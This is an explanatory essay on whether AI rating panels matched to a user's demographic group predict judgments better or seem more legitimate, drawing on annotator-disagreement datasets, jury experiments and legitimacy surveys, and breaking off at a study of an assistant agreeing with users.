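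Anwar and colleagues found that when the jury pool included Black people, the conviction rate fell for Black defendants and rose for White ones. This rules out one innocent explanation, that Black jurors simply demanded more proof than White jurors whoever was on trial, because both rates would then have fallen. Jurors of at least one race must therefore have judged the evidence differently depending on the defendant's race, although we can't tell from the figures which jurors did so.

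Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of the evidence by having people rate it from trial transcripts that omit the defendants' race. Lehmann and Smith came closest to having such a measure, since they knew the judge's opinion of the evidence. But a judge can be biased too, and usually knows the defendant's race.

The manager's company could run a similar test more easily than a court can. It could remove the names from past harassment complaints and give the same complaints to several panels, some all male and some mixed. That would show how much a panel's make-up changes its decisions. To find out which kind of panel decides better, the company would need a standard that doesn't come from any of the panels, such as a clear written rule or facts that emerged later.

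## How much of raters' disagreement demographic traits explain

Since evidence can't settle whether a joke is offensive, demographic traits might predict raters' judgments better than they predict jurors' verdicts. Researchers can check this with several datasets that record each rater's judgments and demographic traits.

Wang and colleagues, who tested the post about Canadians, studied three such datasets. The parts they tested have about 81 raters per item in DICES, 33 in D3CODE and nine in POPQUORN. D3CODE's raters come from 21 countries.

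### Three parts of a judgment

Wang and colleagues treat each rating as a sum:

judgment = baseline for the item + demographic shift + residual

The baseline is the share of all raters who find the item offensive, which was 43% (0.43) for the post about Canadians. Suppose 60% of Canadian raters found it offensive. Being Canadian would then raise the expected judgment by 0.17, to 0.60. A Canadian who calls the post offensive (scored as 1) has a residual of 0.40, and one who calls it inoffensive (scored as 0) has a residual of −0.60. The residuals average zero across all Canadian raters.

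How a rater's judgment shifts depends on the text as well as the person. Japanese raters in D3CODE were generally less likely than others to call texts offensive. But when one text touched on a historically sensitive subject for Japan, a Japanese rater found it offensive although most raters did not.

The residual is the disagreement that the recorded traits don't explain. Some of it comes from carelessness or mood, but it also reflects firm convictions that the demographic questions didn't cover.

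No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among raters of the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Country was one of the traits tested, so at least 93.8% of the disagreement in D3CODE was between people from the same country. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while raters overall agreed 63% to 71% of the time.

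These limits apply to one trait at a time. Several traits together could explain more, but Wang and colleagues had too few raters with any given combination to estimate this reliably.

The figures also make group differences look smaller than they are, because both measures square the gap. Suppose two equally large groups call an item offensive at rates p₁ and p₂. Pairs from the same group then agree more often than mixed pairs by

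(p₁ − p₂)².

An agreement difference of 3.1 points therefore corresponds to a gap of about 18 points between the groups, such as 59% against 41%. If opinion on the item is evenly divided overall, the same formula gives the share of variation that group membership explains. A gap of 10 points explains 1%, and a gap of 25 points explains 6.2%.

### Why a weak predictor can decide a panel's vote

A ten-point gap between groups barely helps predict one person's vote. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a comment offensive, guessing each rater's vote from their group would be right 55% of the time. As with mock jurors, though, the gap between panels can be much larger. The table shows how often a panel of twelve raters from each group would cast at least seven "offensive" votes.

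| Share of each group that finds the item offensive | Variation in single votes explained by group | Chance of at least 7 "offensive" votes in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 53% and 26% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 67% and 16% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 88% and 4% |

In the first row, a trait that explains 1% of the variation in single votes doubles the chance that the panel will flag the comment. This happens because the residuals of different people partly cancel out when their votes are averaged, while a shift that they all share does not. If each vote has a residual variance of σ², the average of n independent votes has a residual variance of

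σ²/n.

In the example, each group's rate is 0.05 away from the overall average and σ² is 0.2475. The share of the variation between panels that comes from the choice of group is then

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.2475/n),

which is 1% for a single rater, 11% for a panel of twelve and 50% for a panel of a hundred. The raters' opinions are the same in each case, but a larger panel makes the group difference easier to see and gives it more influence over the result.

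This explains much, but not all, of how juries' verdicts can depend on who sits on them when traits barely predict a person's vote. Giving one of twelve seats to the other group would change the chance of a majority by only about two points, so averaging alone can't explain why adding even one Black person to a Florida jury pool removed a 16-point gap in convictions.

The calculation assumes that votes are independent: once we know the group and the item, knowing one rater's vote doesn't help predict another's. People who rate alone may come close to this, but simulated raters may not, because copies of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two votes were 0.2, twelve votes would average out personal differences only as well as about four independent votes. If all twelve raters always voted the same way, the panels' chances of flagging the comment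 would be 55% and 45%, the same as for single raters.

Discussion also breaks the assumption, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the effect. If jurors form their first opinions separately and the minority then gives in, the majority on the first vote decides the outcome, so the calculation still holds.

The effect again depends on opinion being closely divided. If 26% of one group and 16% of the other find a comment offensive, the gap is still ten points, but a panel of twelve from the first group would produce at least seven "offensive" votes only 2% of the time, and a panel from the second only 0.1% of the time. Only about 17% of items in Wang and colleagues' datasets were closely divided, meaning that between 40% and 60% of raters found them offensive.

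### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models make better predictions when given a rater's traits. For individual judgments, the traits barely helped the models that only received instructions. In four smaller models that the researchers trained for the task, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.5% when the models also had to reason about the rater's traits.

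The results looked better when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of an item's raters and compared them with the real share who found it offensive. The untrained models' average squared error was 0.191 without traits and 0.128 with traits and reasoning about them, so the typical error fell from roughly 44 percentage points to 36. Predictions for particular groups also improved, but by less.

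Wang and colleagues explain this pattern with the σ²/n formula. The residual hides any improvement in predicting a single rater's ratings, but averaging over many raters shrinks the residual, which makes the improvement visible.

Part of the gain may come simply from profiles making the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the post can't distinguish between raters, so it will tend to predict that everyone or no one is offended. Varied answers produce a more moderate average even if the model is wrong about which raters object. There is some evidence for this. When models without profiles estimated the baseline directly, they put it below 10% for 37.1% of items, but it was actually that low for only 16.8%. Adding profiles and reasoning reduced the 37.1% to 25.6%.

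The models were much worse at predicting which groups would react unusually to a particular item. Even the best version predicted the direction of such reactions correctly less than four percentage points more often than chance. Demographic profiles seem to have helped the models predict disagreement, but hardly helped them identify which groups would disagree. A company might benefit from such a model if it wants to know how divisive a message is, but it should not rely on the model to learn what a particular group, such as men, thinks of the message.

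### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about an individual from a fact about a group. If 55% of women find a joke offensive, anyone who concludes that a particular woman does has a 45% chance of being wrong.

Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2023 paper on raters. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* that Orlikowski's team started with a model that learned each rater's habits separately, then added layers for demographic groups. If people in a group judged alike, the model could have used what it learned about one member to predict another, but the added layers brought no significant improvement. In a 2025 follow-up, Orlikowski's team trained language models to predict individuals' reactions to texts. Wang and colleagues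 list it among the studies that found little benefit from demographic information or even harm.

Henderson and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Deng and colleagues, which found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters in eight datasets.

More personal information does not necessarily make people's judgments much easier to predict. Henderson and colleagues tried to predict verdicts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each verdict, their model used other comments by the person who gave it, which might mention a job, a divorce or an opinion about the police. It predicted 71.4% of verdicts correctly with five comments on subjects similar to the dispute, and 67.1% with five random ones. Using up to thirty comments did not improve on five. About 70% of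 all verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always guessing "not at fault" would have been nearly as accurate as the model's better result, though it would never have identified a critic.

The ecological fallacy is a problem for the widow because she wants advice that suits her. A panel of women her age can tell her what such women tend to think, but not whether she is typical of them.

### Describing what people value

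A value profile is a short written description of what a person cares about. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether such profiles predict ratings better than demographic labels do. Their method had three steps:

1. A language model read some of a rater's past judgments and wrote a description of the values that might explain them.
2. A second model learned to predict judgments from such descriptions, using half of the raters for training.
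3. The researchers tested it on the other half, using judgments that had played no part in writing the profiles.

They then measured how much the profile improved the predictions:

usable information = prediction loss without facts about the rater − loss with them.

The loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the answer the rater chose. Sorensen and colleagues trained separate models that received either demographic traits or the past judgments themselves, so they could compare all three kinds of information on the same scale.

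Raters' past judgments were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four large datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the past judgments the model used to write them. Demographics usually gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, even though the model received all the recorded traits at once. This fits the mock-trial finding that jurors' attitudes predict verdicts better than their race or sex does.

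The comparison favors profiles in one respect, because they come from the rater's own judgments on the same kind of task. Someone who has seen you reject ten crude jokes will predict your reaction to the eleventh better than someone who knows only your age. AI developers often have records of such judgments, so they can use this advantage in practice. A profile is also easier to check than a list of ratings. The widow could read hers, see that it overstates how much she values independence, and correct it.

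Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort raters into groups. They wrote 100 candidate profiles, chose a small set that together best predicted the training raters' judgments, and assigned each new rater to the profile that best fit their known judgments. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information for DICES and 51% for OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions. Eight groups did about as well on those datasets as giving each rater a personal profile. The groups predicted judgments better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

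Two other datasets, one on hate speech and one on moral judgments, were harder to divide this way, and grouping preserved a smaller share of the information. Still, the result suggests that a developer could also choose a panel's raters by how they judge, then check whether the panel leaves out any race, sex or age group.

Answers to a short questionnaire can also explain some of raters' disagreement. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or humility, they saw in posts from X. Although the participants had passed a short training task, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, where 1 means they ranked the 19 values identically.

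The researchers then chose 25 of the questions that divided people most. A model given a person's answers to these questions predicted that person's ratings of new posts with a correlation of 0.33. A model trained to predict the consensus reached 0.29. Most of the gain over using another person's ratings therefore came from predicting the consensus well, and the answers to the 25 questions added a little more.

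For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Age made a difference for only one value, interpersonal conformity. But this study measured what people see in a text, and two people can both see tradition in a post when only one of them approves of it.

### What value surveys find

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 American adults how an AI should behave in ten scenarios. Each scenario set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, someone who has had a bad day at work asks an AI for a resignation letter. The AI can first discuss the person's savings and health insurance, or respect the decision and write the letter. Participants saw each choice twice, with the options in opposite orders, and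 only consistent answers counted toward their value profile.

People disagreed widely about which value should come first. Safety came first for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. But demographic traits predicted little of this disagreement. Older people gave somewhat more weight to autonomy (a correlation of 0.089), and people who considered themselves good with technology gave it somewhat less (−0.109). Each trait accounts for about 1% of the variation in that weight (the square of the correlation).

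Women gave equity about 3 percentage points more weight than men did, which is noticeable because the average weight on equity was only 16%. On each of the other four values, men and women differed by less than 1.5 points. Politics had a similarly small effect. More conservative people tended to give equity less weight (a correlation of −0.106), and knowing people's politics barely helped predict which value they ranked first.

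The survey may understate the real differences. Each profile is based on at most ten answers, and the random error in such a short test weakens correlations. Even so, if half of the variation in the equity scores were random error, the corrected correlation with politics would be only about 0.15. A more serious limit is that each pair of values appeared in just one story, so a person who supported autonomy in a story about satire might have opposed it in one about guns.

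People are even less divided about everyday advice. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected 23,000 judgments from 550 people, mostly in the United States and England. The judgments were about dilemmas such as whether a manager frightened by layoffs should admit it to a team that is also worried. Each dilemma had one option that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and another that expressed its opposite.

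Women chose the empathetic option 41% of the time and men 43%. Americans and English people both chose it 42% of the time. People aged 55 and over differed from those under 35 by five points on empathy and by less on the other three traits (assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions).

The widow's question is close to this kind of dilemma, so a panel of women her age may well give her the same advice as a mixed one. But these are averages over more than 2,000 scenarios, and opposite gaps in different scenarios can cancel out. For example, older people might recommend moving in with family more often but be less willing to lend them money, and the averages would not show either tendency.

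### Where larger gaps appear

Demographic traits usually explain little of raters' disagreement, but politics is the clearest exception. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics carried more information than value profiles on only one dataset, the OpinionQA survey, because political affiliation predicted people's answers so well. Epstein and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely than others to see six of the 19 values in posts, including humility, hedonism and concern for nature. Henderson and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues that linked raters' political attitudes to how toxic they found a text.

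Politics predicts more than age or sex on such questions, probably because people choose a party partly for its beliefs. A user has better evidence for choosing a conservative panel for questions about taxes than for choosing a panel of men for questions about jokes.

The same reasoning should apply to religion, but the evidence is weaker. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. How important religion was to a person did not significantly predict their ratings. But this measures how religious people are, not what they believe, so it would group a devout Catholic with a devout Hindu. Conservative participants were also more religious, so some of religion's influence may appear in the analysis as the influence of politics. An average over 150 varied requests could also hide a large gap on the few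 topics where a religion has an explicit teaching, such as abortion.

Li and colleagues found that traits mattered more in combination. On their own, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings. Adding interactions, in which the effect of one trait depends on another, raised this to 6.9%. For instance, political differences were larger among people who had experienced more abuse online, a pattern that choosing a panel by politics alone would miss.

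These percentages are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures because Li and colleagues measured variation across all requests, from harmless to terrible. Features of the requests explained 27.3% of that variation, and raters' traits cannot explain the part that comes from differences between requests.

The estimate for interactions is also probably too high. The 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people, and the statistical model accounted for differences between requests but not for individual habits beyond the recorded traits. If one highly educated participant happened to be lenient, the model would count that person's 150 ratings as 150 pieces of evidence about education. With 24 predictors and 100 people, some of the apparent effect of combined traits may come from the habits of a few individuals.

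Some of the largest gaps between groups may depend on what a text is about and whom it targets. The post about Canadians, the text about Japanese history and the comment about covid deaths that divided Democratic and Republican raters are examples. Li and colleagues similarly found that race, sexual orientation and politics each slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. A group's general tendency is therefore a poor guide to its reaction to a particular text, and the relevant trait can change from one question to the next. For a harassment complaint about a religious insult, the manager would learn more from the raters' religion than from their sex.

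In DVMap's tests on the World Values Survey, a trained model given a person's country and ten other traits got more than half of the answers wrong. Country should be one of the most predictive traits, since people in different countries grow up with different laws, religions and customs. Like the D3CODE ratings, this result suggests that the members of a "Japanese" or "Brazilian" panel would disagree a great deal.

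Most of today's datasets have too few raters per item to show reliably which questions divide demographic groups. A study needs about 390 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap on one evenly divided question at the usual 5% significance level. D3CODE has about 33 raters per item in total. Detecting a 30-point gap, such as 65% against 35%, takes only about 40 raters from each group. With a gap that size, a panel of twelve from the first group would cast at least seven "offensive" votes about 79% of the time, compared with about 8% for a panel from the second. A company that wants to offer panels by sex or religion could afford to test for gaps of this size, starting with its most contested questions.

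## Whether matched panels are accepted as more legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept a decision-maker's right to decide, as measured by surveys or behavior. The widow might trust advice from a panel of women over 65 more than the same advice from a mixed panel, because it came from women like her. The manager's employees might accept a ruling on harassment from one panel and reject the same ruling from another.

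People can accept a panel's decisions even when it has no right to make them. Many White people in the segregated American South accepted the verdicts of all-White juries, but their acceptance did not justify keeping Black citizens off those juries. Experiments that measure whether people accept a matched panel therefore can't show whether it has the right to decide.

### Two reasons to like a panel

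Most research on legitimacy compares mixed panels with panels drawn from a single group, so it doesn't directly test matched panels. Everyone affected by a mixed panel's decision can see that its members come from several groups. A matched panel consists of people who resemble one user, and the next user may have a different panel.

A woman may prefer a half-female council to an all-male one because she wants people like herself on it, or because she thinks any council should include both sexes. Only the first reason supports identity matching. Men's answers help separate the two, because if people simply want decision-makers who resemble them, men should prefer the all-male council.

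In *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*, Abramson discusses two kinds of jury diversity. Juries have first-order diversity if each one mirrors the community, and second-order diversity if they differ from one another, so that one may be mostly Black and the next mostly White. If every user of an assistant chose a panel from their own group, the panels would have second-order diversity, but each would be uniform. The company could truthfully advertise the diversity of its raters even if no user got a mixed panel.

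### How observers rate juries

After a Los Angeles jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, 67% of people in a survey agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than juries of a single race. Carbone and Plaut cite this figure in *Diversity and the Civil Jury*. But a question like this makes it obvious which answer sounds better. An experiment avoids some of this problem by showing each participant only one kind of jury.

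Carbone and Plaut describe an experiment from Ellis and Diamond's *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition* (2003), in which adults eligible for jury service judged a criminal case. Participants read about either a racially mixed jury or a jury of one race, which either convicted or acquitted the defendant. They thought the trial was fairer with a mixed jury when the jury convicted, but the jury's racial make-up made no difference to perceived fairness when it acquitted.

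A likely reason is that an acquittal gives observers little cause to suspect prejudice against the defendant. If so, the make-up of a company's panel is likely to matter most for decisions that hurt someone, such as a ban from a forum or a finding of harassment.

Carbone and Plaut argue that how much a jury's make-up matters to observers depends on what they already believe about groups. Someone who thinks different groups see a case differently may distrust a jury that leaves one out, while someone who thinks race has no bearing on how jurors judge has little reason to care about the jurors' race.

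These beliefs affect acceptance whether or not they are true. If the widow assumes women her age think alike, she may trust a panel of them more, even though age explains little of the disagreement in most rating data. A company that advertised "advice from women like you" could gain her trust by encouraging a stereotype.

### Why men may prefer a mixed council

Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, asked a representative sample of Americans to read an invented newspaper article about sexual harassment policy. In the article, an eight-member state legislative committee, either all male or half female, voted to raise or lower the penalties for harassment. The two surveys covered more than 1,800 people, according to Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate*.

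Both men and women thought the process was fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the decision when half the committee was female. This was true of both Republicans and Democrats, regardless of how the committee voted. Another group showed the same preference when they read about penalties for mistreating farm animals.

The committee's make-up affected people's opinions of the decision itself only when the committee lowered the penalties for harassment. In that case, men responded especially strongly to women's presence. As in Ellis and Diamond's experiment, people paid more attention to who had decided when the decision might harm someone.

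A preference for decision-makers like themselves can't explain the men's answers, because the all-male committee was more like them. So the manager may be wrong to expect that an all-male panel will at least satisfy his male employees.

Adding one woman might not help him either, because the benefit of women's presence disappeared in a preliminary test of a panel with one woman and seven men. A half-female panel would probably look more legitimate, but he could fill those places with women who share his tolerance for crude jokes. The researchers worry about such tactics, and Pacific Standard quotes them calling it "deeply troubling" that including women makes people more willing to accept decisions against women's interests.

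Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo also ran a larger experiment in twelve democracies (*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, 2025). Participants read about a city council that required workplace training on either sexual harassment or the mistreatment of farm animals. In some versions the council had eight men, and in others it had four men and four women. Some of the balanced councils had been elected under a rule that every party must run equal numbers of male and female candidates. The researchers surveyed more than 17,000 people and analyzed the answers of 13,274, after removing those who rushed or misremembered what they had read.

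The table shows how much higher people rated the mixed councils than the all-male council, in standard deviations.

| What people rated | Mixed council, no rule mentioned | Mixed council elected under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on harassment training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Procedure, harassment training | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Decision on animal training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Procedure, animal training | 0.70 | 0.65 |

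If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the mixed council has a 73% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the all-male one. For a gap of 0.30, the chance is 58%. If the council's make-up had no effect, it would be 50%.

The ratings of procedure probably exaggerate how much people would care about the council's gender composition in ordinary life. One of the three questions behind them told people to think about that composition before judging whether the process was fair. An employee who receives a ruling from an AI gets no such reminder. The questions about the decision came immediately after the story and didn't mention the council's composition, so their result, 0.30, is a better guide.

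The rule about candidates is relevant to AI because a company that balances a panel also chooses people partly by their traits. On average, knowing about the rule lowered people's ratings of the mixed council only a little. But in the United States and Britain, people who knew about the rule rated its decision on harassment no better than the all-male council's, although they still considered the mixed council's procedure fairer. Only 443 Americans took part in this comparison, about 150 for each version of the council, so it could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

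That rule also applied equally to every party. People have a much better reason to object when one side in a dispute chooses the panel, and these experiments don't measure how strongly they would object.

### Who decides and what they decide

The council in the twelve-country experiment always approved the training, so the results can't show whether people care more about who decides or about getting the decision they want. In *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, Kao, Lust and colleagues (2023) varied both. They telephoned 4,754 people in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia and presented an excerpt from an invented radio show in which a legislative committee, either all male or half female, decided for or against raising the penalties for domestic violence.

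The mixed committee raised ratings of the decision by 7% of a standard deviation and ratings of the committee and its procedure by 13%, although Kao and colleagues had predicted that people in these more conservative societies would think less of a committee with women on it. *Reproduction and Robustness of Kao et al. (2024)* (Brailey, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) later reproduced the analysis.

The committee's decision affected ratings far more than whether it included women. Raising the penalties improved ratings of the decision by about 0.6 standard deviations, almost 8.5 times as much as including women did. It also improved ratings of the committee and its procedure about four times as much as including women did, so people judged the process partly by whether they liked the result.

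Even these figures may understate the effect of getting one's own way, because not everyone wanted higher penalties. About one in five Jordanians, one in four Moroccans and one in three Tunisians opposed them. Suppose that a quarter of all participants were opposed, and that the increase lowered their ratings by the same amount, x, as it raised everyone else's. The average effect would then be

0.75x − 0.25x = 0.5x.

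An average of 0.6 would mean x is 1.2 standard deviations, about 17 times the effect of including women. This is a rough estimate, because opponents may not have reacted as strongly as supporters.

The mixed committee's advantage in procedure, 0.13, is also far smaller than the 0.85 in the twelve-country experiment. Differences in countries, topics and the use of telephone interviews may explain some of the gap, but the twelve-country experiment also reminded participants about gender, which probably contributed.

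Letting users choose their panel might make them more willing to accept its answers even if resemblance has little effect. But Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference. Those experiments were about political decisions. A widow who picks the panel for her own private question has much more control than a citizen with a small say in public policy, so she may value the choice more.

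### When people want their own group

One of Mansbridge's conditions for descriptive representation is that a group doubts the government's right to decide for it. *Does Descriptive Representation Increase Acceptance of Judicial Decisions?* (2026) offers some support for this from a survey experiment that varied a judge's identity. Descriptive representation raised support for a court's decision among African Americans who already distrusted the courts, unless they opposed the decision. The experiment found no such effect among Hispanics or Native Americans.

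A court most needs to persuade the people who opposed its decision. Kao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arnesen and Yvette Peters for the idea that descriptive representation can make people more willing to accept unfavorable decisions, but the experiment with judges found no such effect. If its result applies to AI, a matched panel would make users happier with answers they already find acceptable but do little to make them accept answers they dislike.

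Education provides more evidence that people want deciders like themselves. *Where you sit is where you stand*, a survey experiment with both politicians and citizens, found that people strongly favored politicians whose education matched their own. It found little sign that people value having different levels of education among politicians for the good of society as a whole.

This seems to conflict with men's preference for mixed councils. One possible explanation is that people have often heard all-male panels criticized as unfair, while few have heard the same complaint about a parliament full of graduates. People may prefer their own group unless doing so violates a widely known standard of fairness. Age may be more like education in this respect, in which case the widow would like her matched panel more than the research on gender suggests.

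Making an institution more legitimate to one group can also make it less legitimate to another. *Does Descriptive Race Representation Enhance Institutional Legitimacy* (Scherer and Curry, 2010) found that having more Black judges in US federal courts raised the courts' legitimacy among Black participants but lowered White participants' support, though reactions also depended on people's ideology. The experiment with judges' identities found a similar backlash among White people who trusted the courts, when a minority judge made a decision they disliked.

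These reactions mean that a deployer can't assume a change that reassures one group will reassure everyone. They don't show that the courts should have fewer Black judges, because White participants' disapproval only shows how legitimate they perceive the courts to be, and it may come from prejudice.

### Who else has to accept the result

In 1992 a mostly White jury in Simi Valley, California, cleared four police officers of nearly all charges over the beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist. The officers had good reason to accept the verdict, but much of Los Angeles rejected it, and riots followed. A court needs the losing side and the public, as well as the winning side, to accept its verdicts.

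Only the widow needs to accept her panel, because the answer affects nobody else. The manager needs acceptance from the employee who complained, the employee who sent the message and colleagues who may one day be in either position. His own trust in the panel is weak evidence that they will trust it too.

Surveys about AI can miss the differences between kinds of acceptance. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes Koenig's distinction between being willing to use AI, being willing to let it make a decision, and thinking its adoption is good for society. An employee might happily use an assistant to write emails but refuse to let it decide a harassment complaint. High satisfaction among people who chose their own panels would therefore not show that others accept those panels' rulings.

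Some employees may welcome an AI's ruling because they distrust the manager. Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar, who found in research on content moderation that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. But the manager would probably lose this advantage if employees learned that he had picked the panel.

Gordon and colleagues expect jury learning to make automated decisions more legitimate. They cite earlier research showing that juries of a platform's own members can make contested decisions seem more legitimate. But jury learning only predicts how jurors would vote, and users who accept a real verdict from their peers may not accept a predicted one.

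The system can report the panel's make-up with its verdict, for example that 58% of a jury of six men and six women would probably call a comment toxic. This could help a balanced panel gain acceptance. If the manager used twelve men, the same kind of message would give the employee who complained a reason to reject the ruling. The manager could hide the panel's make-up, but any acceptance would then depend on employees not finding out.

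### An experiment with chosen panels

None of these survey experiments let participants choose a panel and then live with its decision. Gordon and colleagues' moderators chose panels, but for an imaginary community whose members never reacted to the results. An online forum could run a more direct test on disputes between a person who wrote a comment and a person who reported it:

1. Both people say whether they would like a panel from their own group or a mixed one.
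2. The researchers use only comments on which all the available panels agree, so the verdict is the same whichever panel decides.
3. A random draw determines whether the writer's choice, the reporter's choice or a mixed panel settles the dispute.
4. Both people learn the verdict, who was on the panel and who chose it.
5. The researchers ask how fair the process was and record who appeals, breaks the rule again or leaves the forum.

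The most informative comparison is between losers who asked for a panel from their own group and got it, and losers who asked for one but got a mixed panel. Comparing people who wanted a matched panel with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who ask for one may already distrust the forum more. Some participants should also get a matched panel without choosing it, to separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of choice.

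The researchers would need to study the opponents just as carefully. If letting a writer choose the panel makes the writer less likely to appeal but the reporter more likely to leave, the forum may gain nothing from offering the choice.

The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a comparison needs about

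15.7/d²

people. For an effect of 0.13, as Kao and colleagues found for procedure, that is about 930 people per group. If half of the participants lose their disputes and one in five asks for a matched panel, only a tenth of them belong in the main comparison. The forum would then need about 9,300 people for each version of the panel, and about 32,000 to detect an effect of 0.07.

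## Whether matching improves judgment or entrenches bias

People can approve of a panel that gives them bad answers. Researchers therefore can't use approval to test whether identity matching improves answers. They need a separate measure of quality, such as how many facts a jury gets right or whether a patient has a useful medical test.

It also matters whether the researchers matched people by demographic traits or by opinions, because evidence that one kind of panel gives bad answers doesn't show that the other does. A panel of women over 65 could disagree with the widow about most things, and a panel that shares her opinions could include many young men.

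### Why mixed juries made fewer errors

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) varied the racial makeup of 29 six-person mock juries in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Most of the jurors had reported for jury duty. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White members and two Black members. Each jury watched a half-hour video about the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault, then discussed the case for up to an hour.

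Sommers had assistants check the discussions against a list of 46 facts from the video. The mixed juries discussed 30.5 of them on average, and the all-White juries 25.9. The mixed juries also made fewer factual errors (4.1 compared with 7.3), although they talked for about twelve minutes longer.

The obvious explanation is that Black jurors knew or noticed things that White jurors missed, but this accounts for little of the difference. Each Black juror was the first to raise 4.70 facts on average. White jurors raised 5.27 each in mixed juries but only 4.32 in all-White ones. If the White jurors in mixed juries had behaved like those in all-White juries, a mixed jury would have discussed

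4 × 4.32 + 2 × 4.70 = 26.7 facts,

less than one more than an all-White jury. Over four-fifths of the mixed juries' advantage therefore came from White jurors, who contributed more when Black jurors were present.

In private ballots cast before anyone discussed the case, 34% of White jurors in mixed juries favored conviction, compared with 51% in all-White juries. Discussion can't explain this difference, so those in mixed juries must have been reacting to who was in the room. Sommers suspects that they wanted to avoid being prejudiced and paid closer attention to the evidence, but he didn't measure their motives.

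The experiment can't show that mixed juries reach better verdicts, because only one jury convicted and the others acquitted or failed to agree. It also covered a single case with a Black defendant and included no all-Black juries. Sommers thought all-Black juries might be as careless as the all-White ones, or might examine the evidence more closely because their members worry about unfair treatment. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of panels drawn only from a dominant group, like the manager's, but it reveals little about how a Black panel chosen by a Black user would judge.

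A jury-learning panel would not get this benefit, however diverse it was. Its votes are predicted from labels that raters gave alone, without knowing who else would be on the panel, so the panel's diversity could not have made the raters more careful. A company that wants more careful judgments would need real people who can see one another and expect to talk.

Making a group more diverse may not change its decision. In the mock juries described in *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, deliberating with more diverse peers changed some individuals' minds, but those changes did not easily translate into different group decisions.

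Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. Sommers cites a 1996 experiment by McLeod, Lobel and Cox in which White participants enjoyed brainstorming more in all-White groups, although racially mixed groups produced more creative and more workable ideas. A company that let users rate their panels might conclude that the more comfortable panel was better.

### Like-minded groups become more extreme

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) matched 63 Coloradans by politics and asked them to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals from Boulder met in small groups with other liberals, and conservatives from Colorado Springs met with other conservatives.

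After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more. The same shift appeared in opinions given anonymously, so people were not just going along with the group in public.

Race can't explain these results, because about 90% of the participants were White and the two cities' groups moved in opposite directions. The members of each group shared a political outlook.

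A group can be right to become more extreme, since it may have heard good arguments. But when two groups move in opposite directions on the same question, at most one can be getting closer to the right answer. They probably move apart because people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already support, whether or not that side is right.

Discussion therefore seems to help some panels and harm others. In Sommers's mixed juries, people who expected to talk to one another were more careful. In Colorado, talking made like-minded people more extreme. A user who chooses a panel by politics would do better to have its members vote separately, as jurors do in jury learning. In Plurals, where simulated citizens can read one another's replies, an all-conservative group might become more extreme, as the people in Colorado Springs did, although language models may not influence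 one another the way people do.

### An assistant that takes the user's side

Even if the panel's members never talk to each other, the user still talks to the assistant. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) studied what happens when a user and an assistant agree. They asked 1,000 people in Britain for their opinion on a subject such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed it for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 told to argue for a randomly chosen side.

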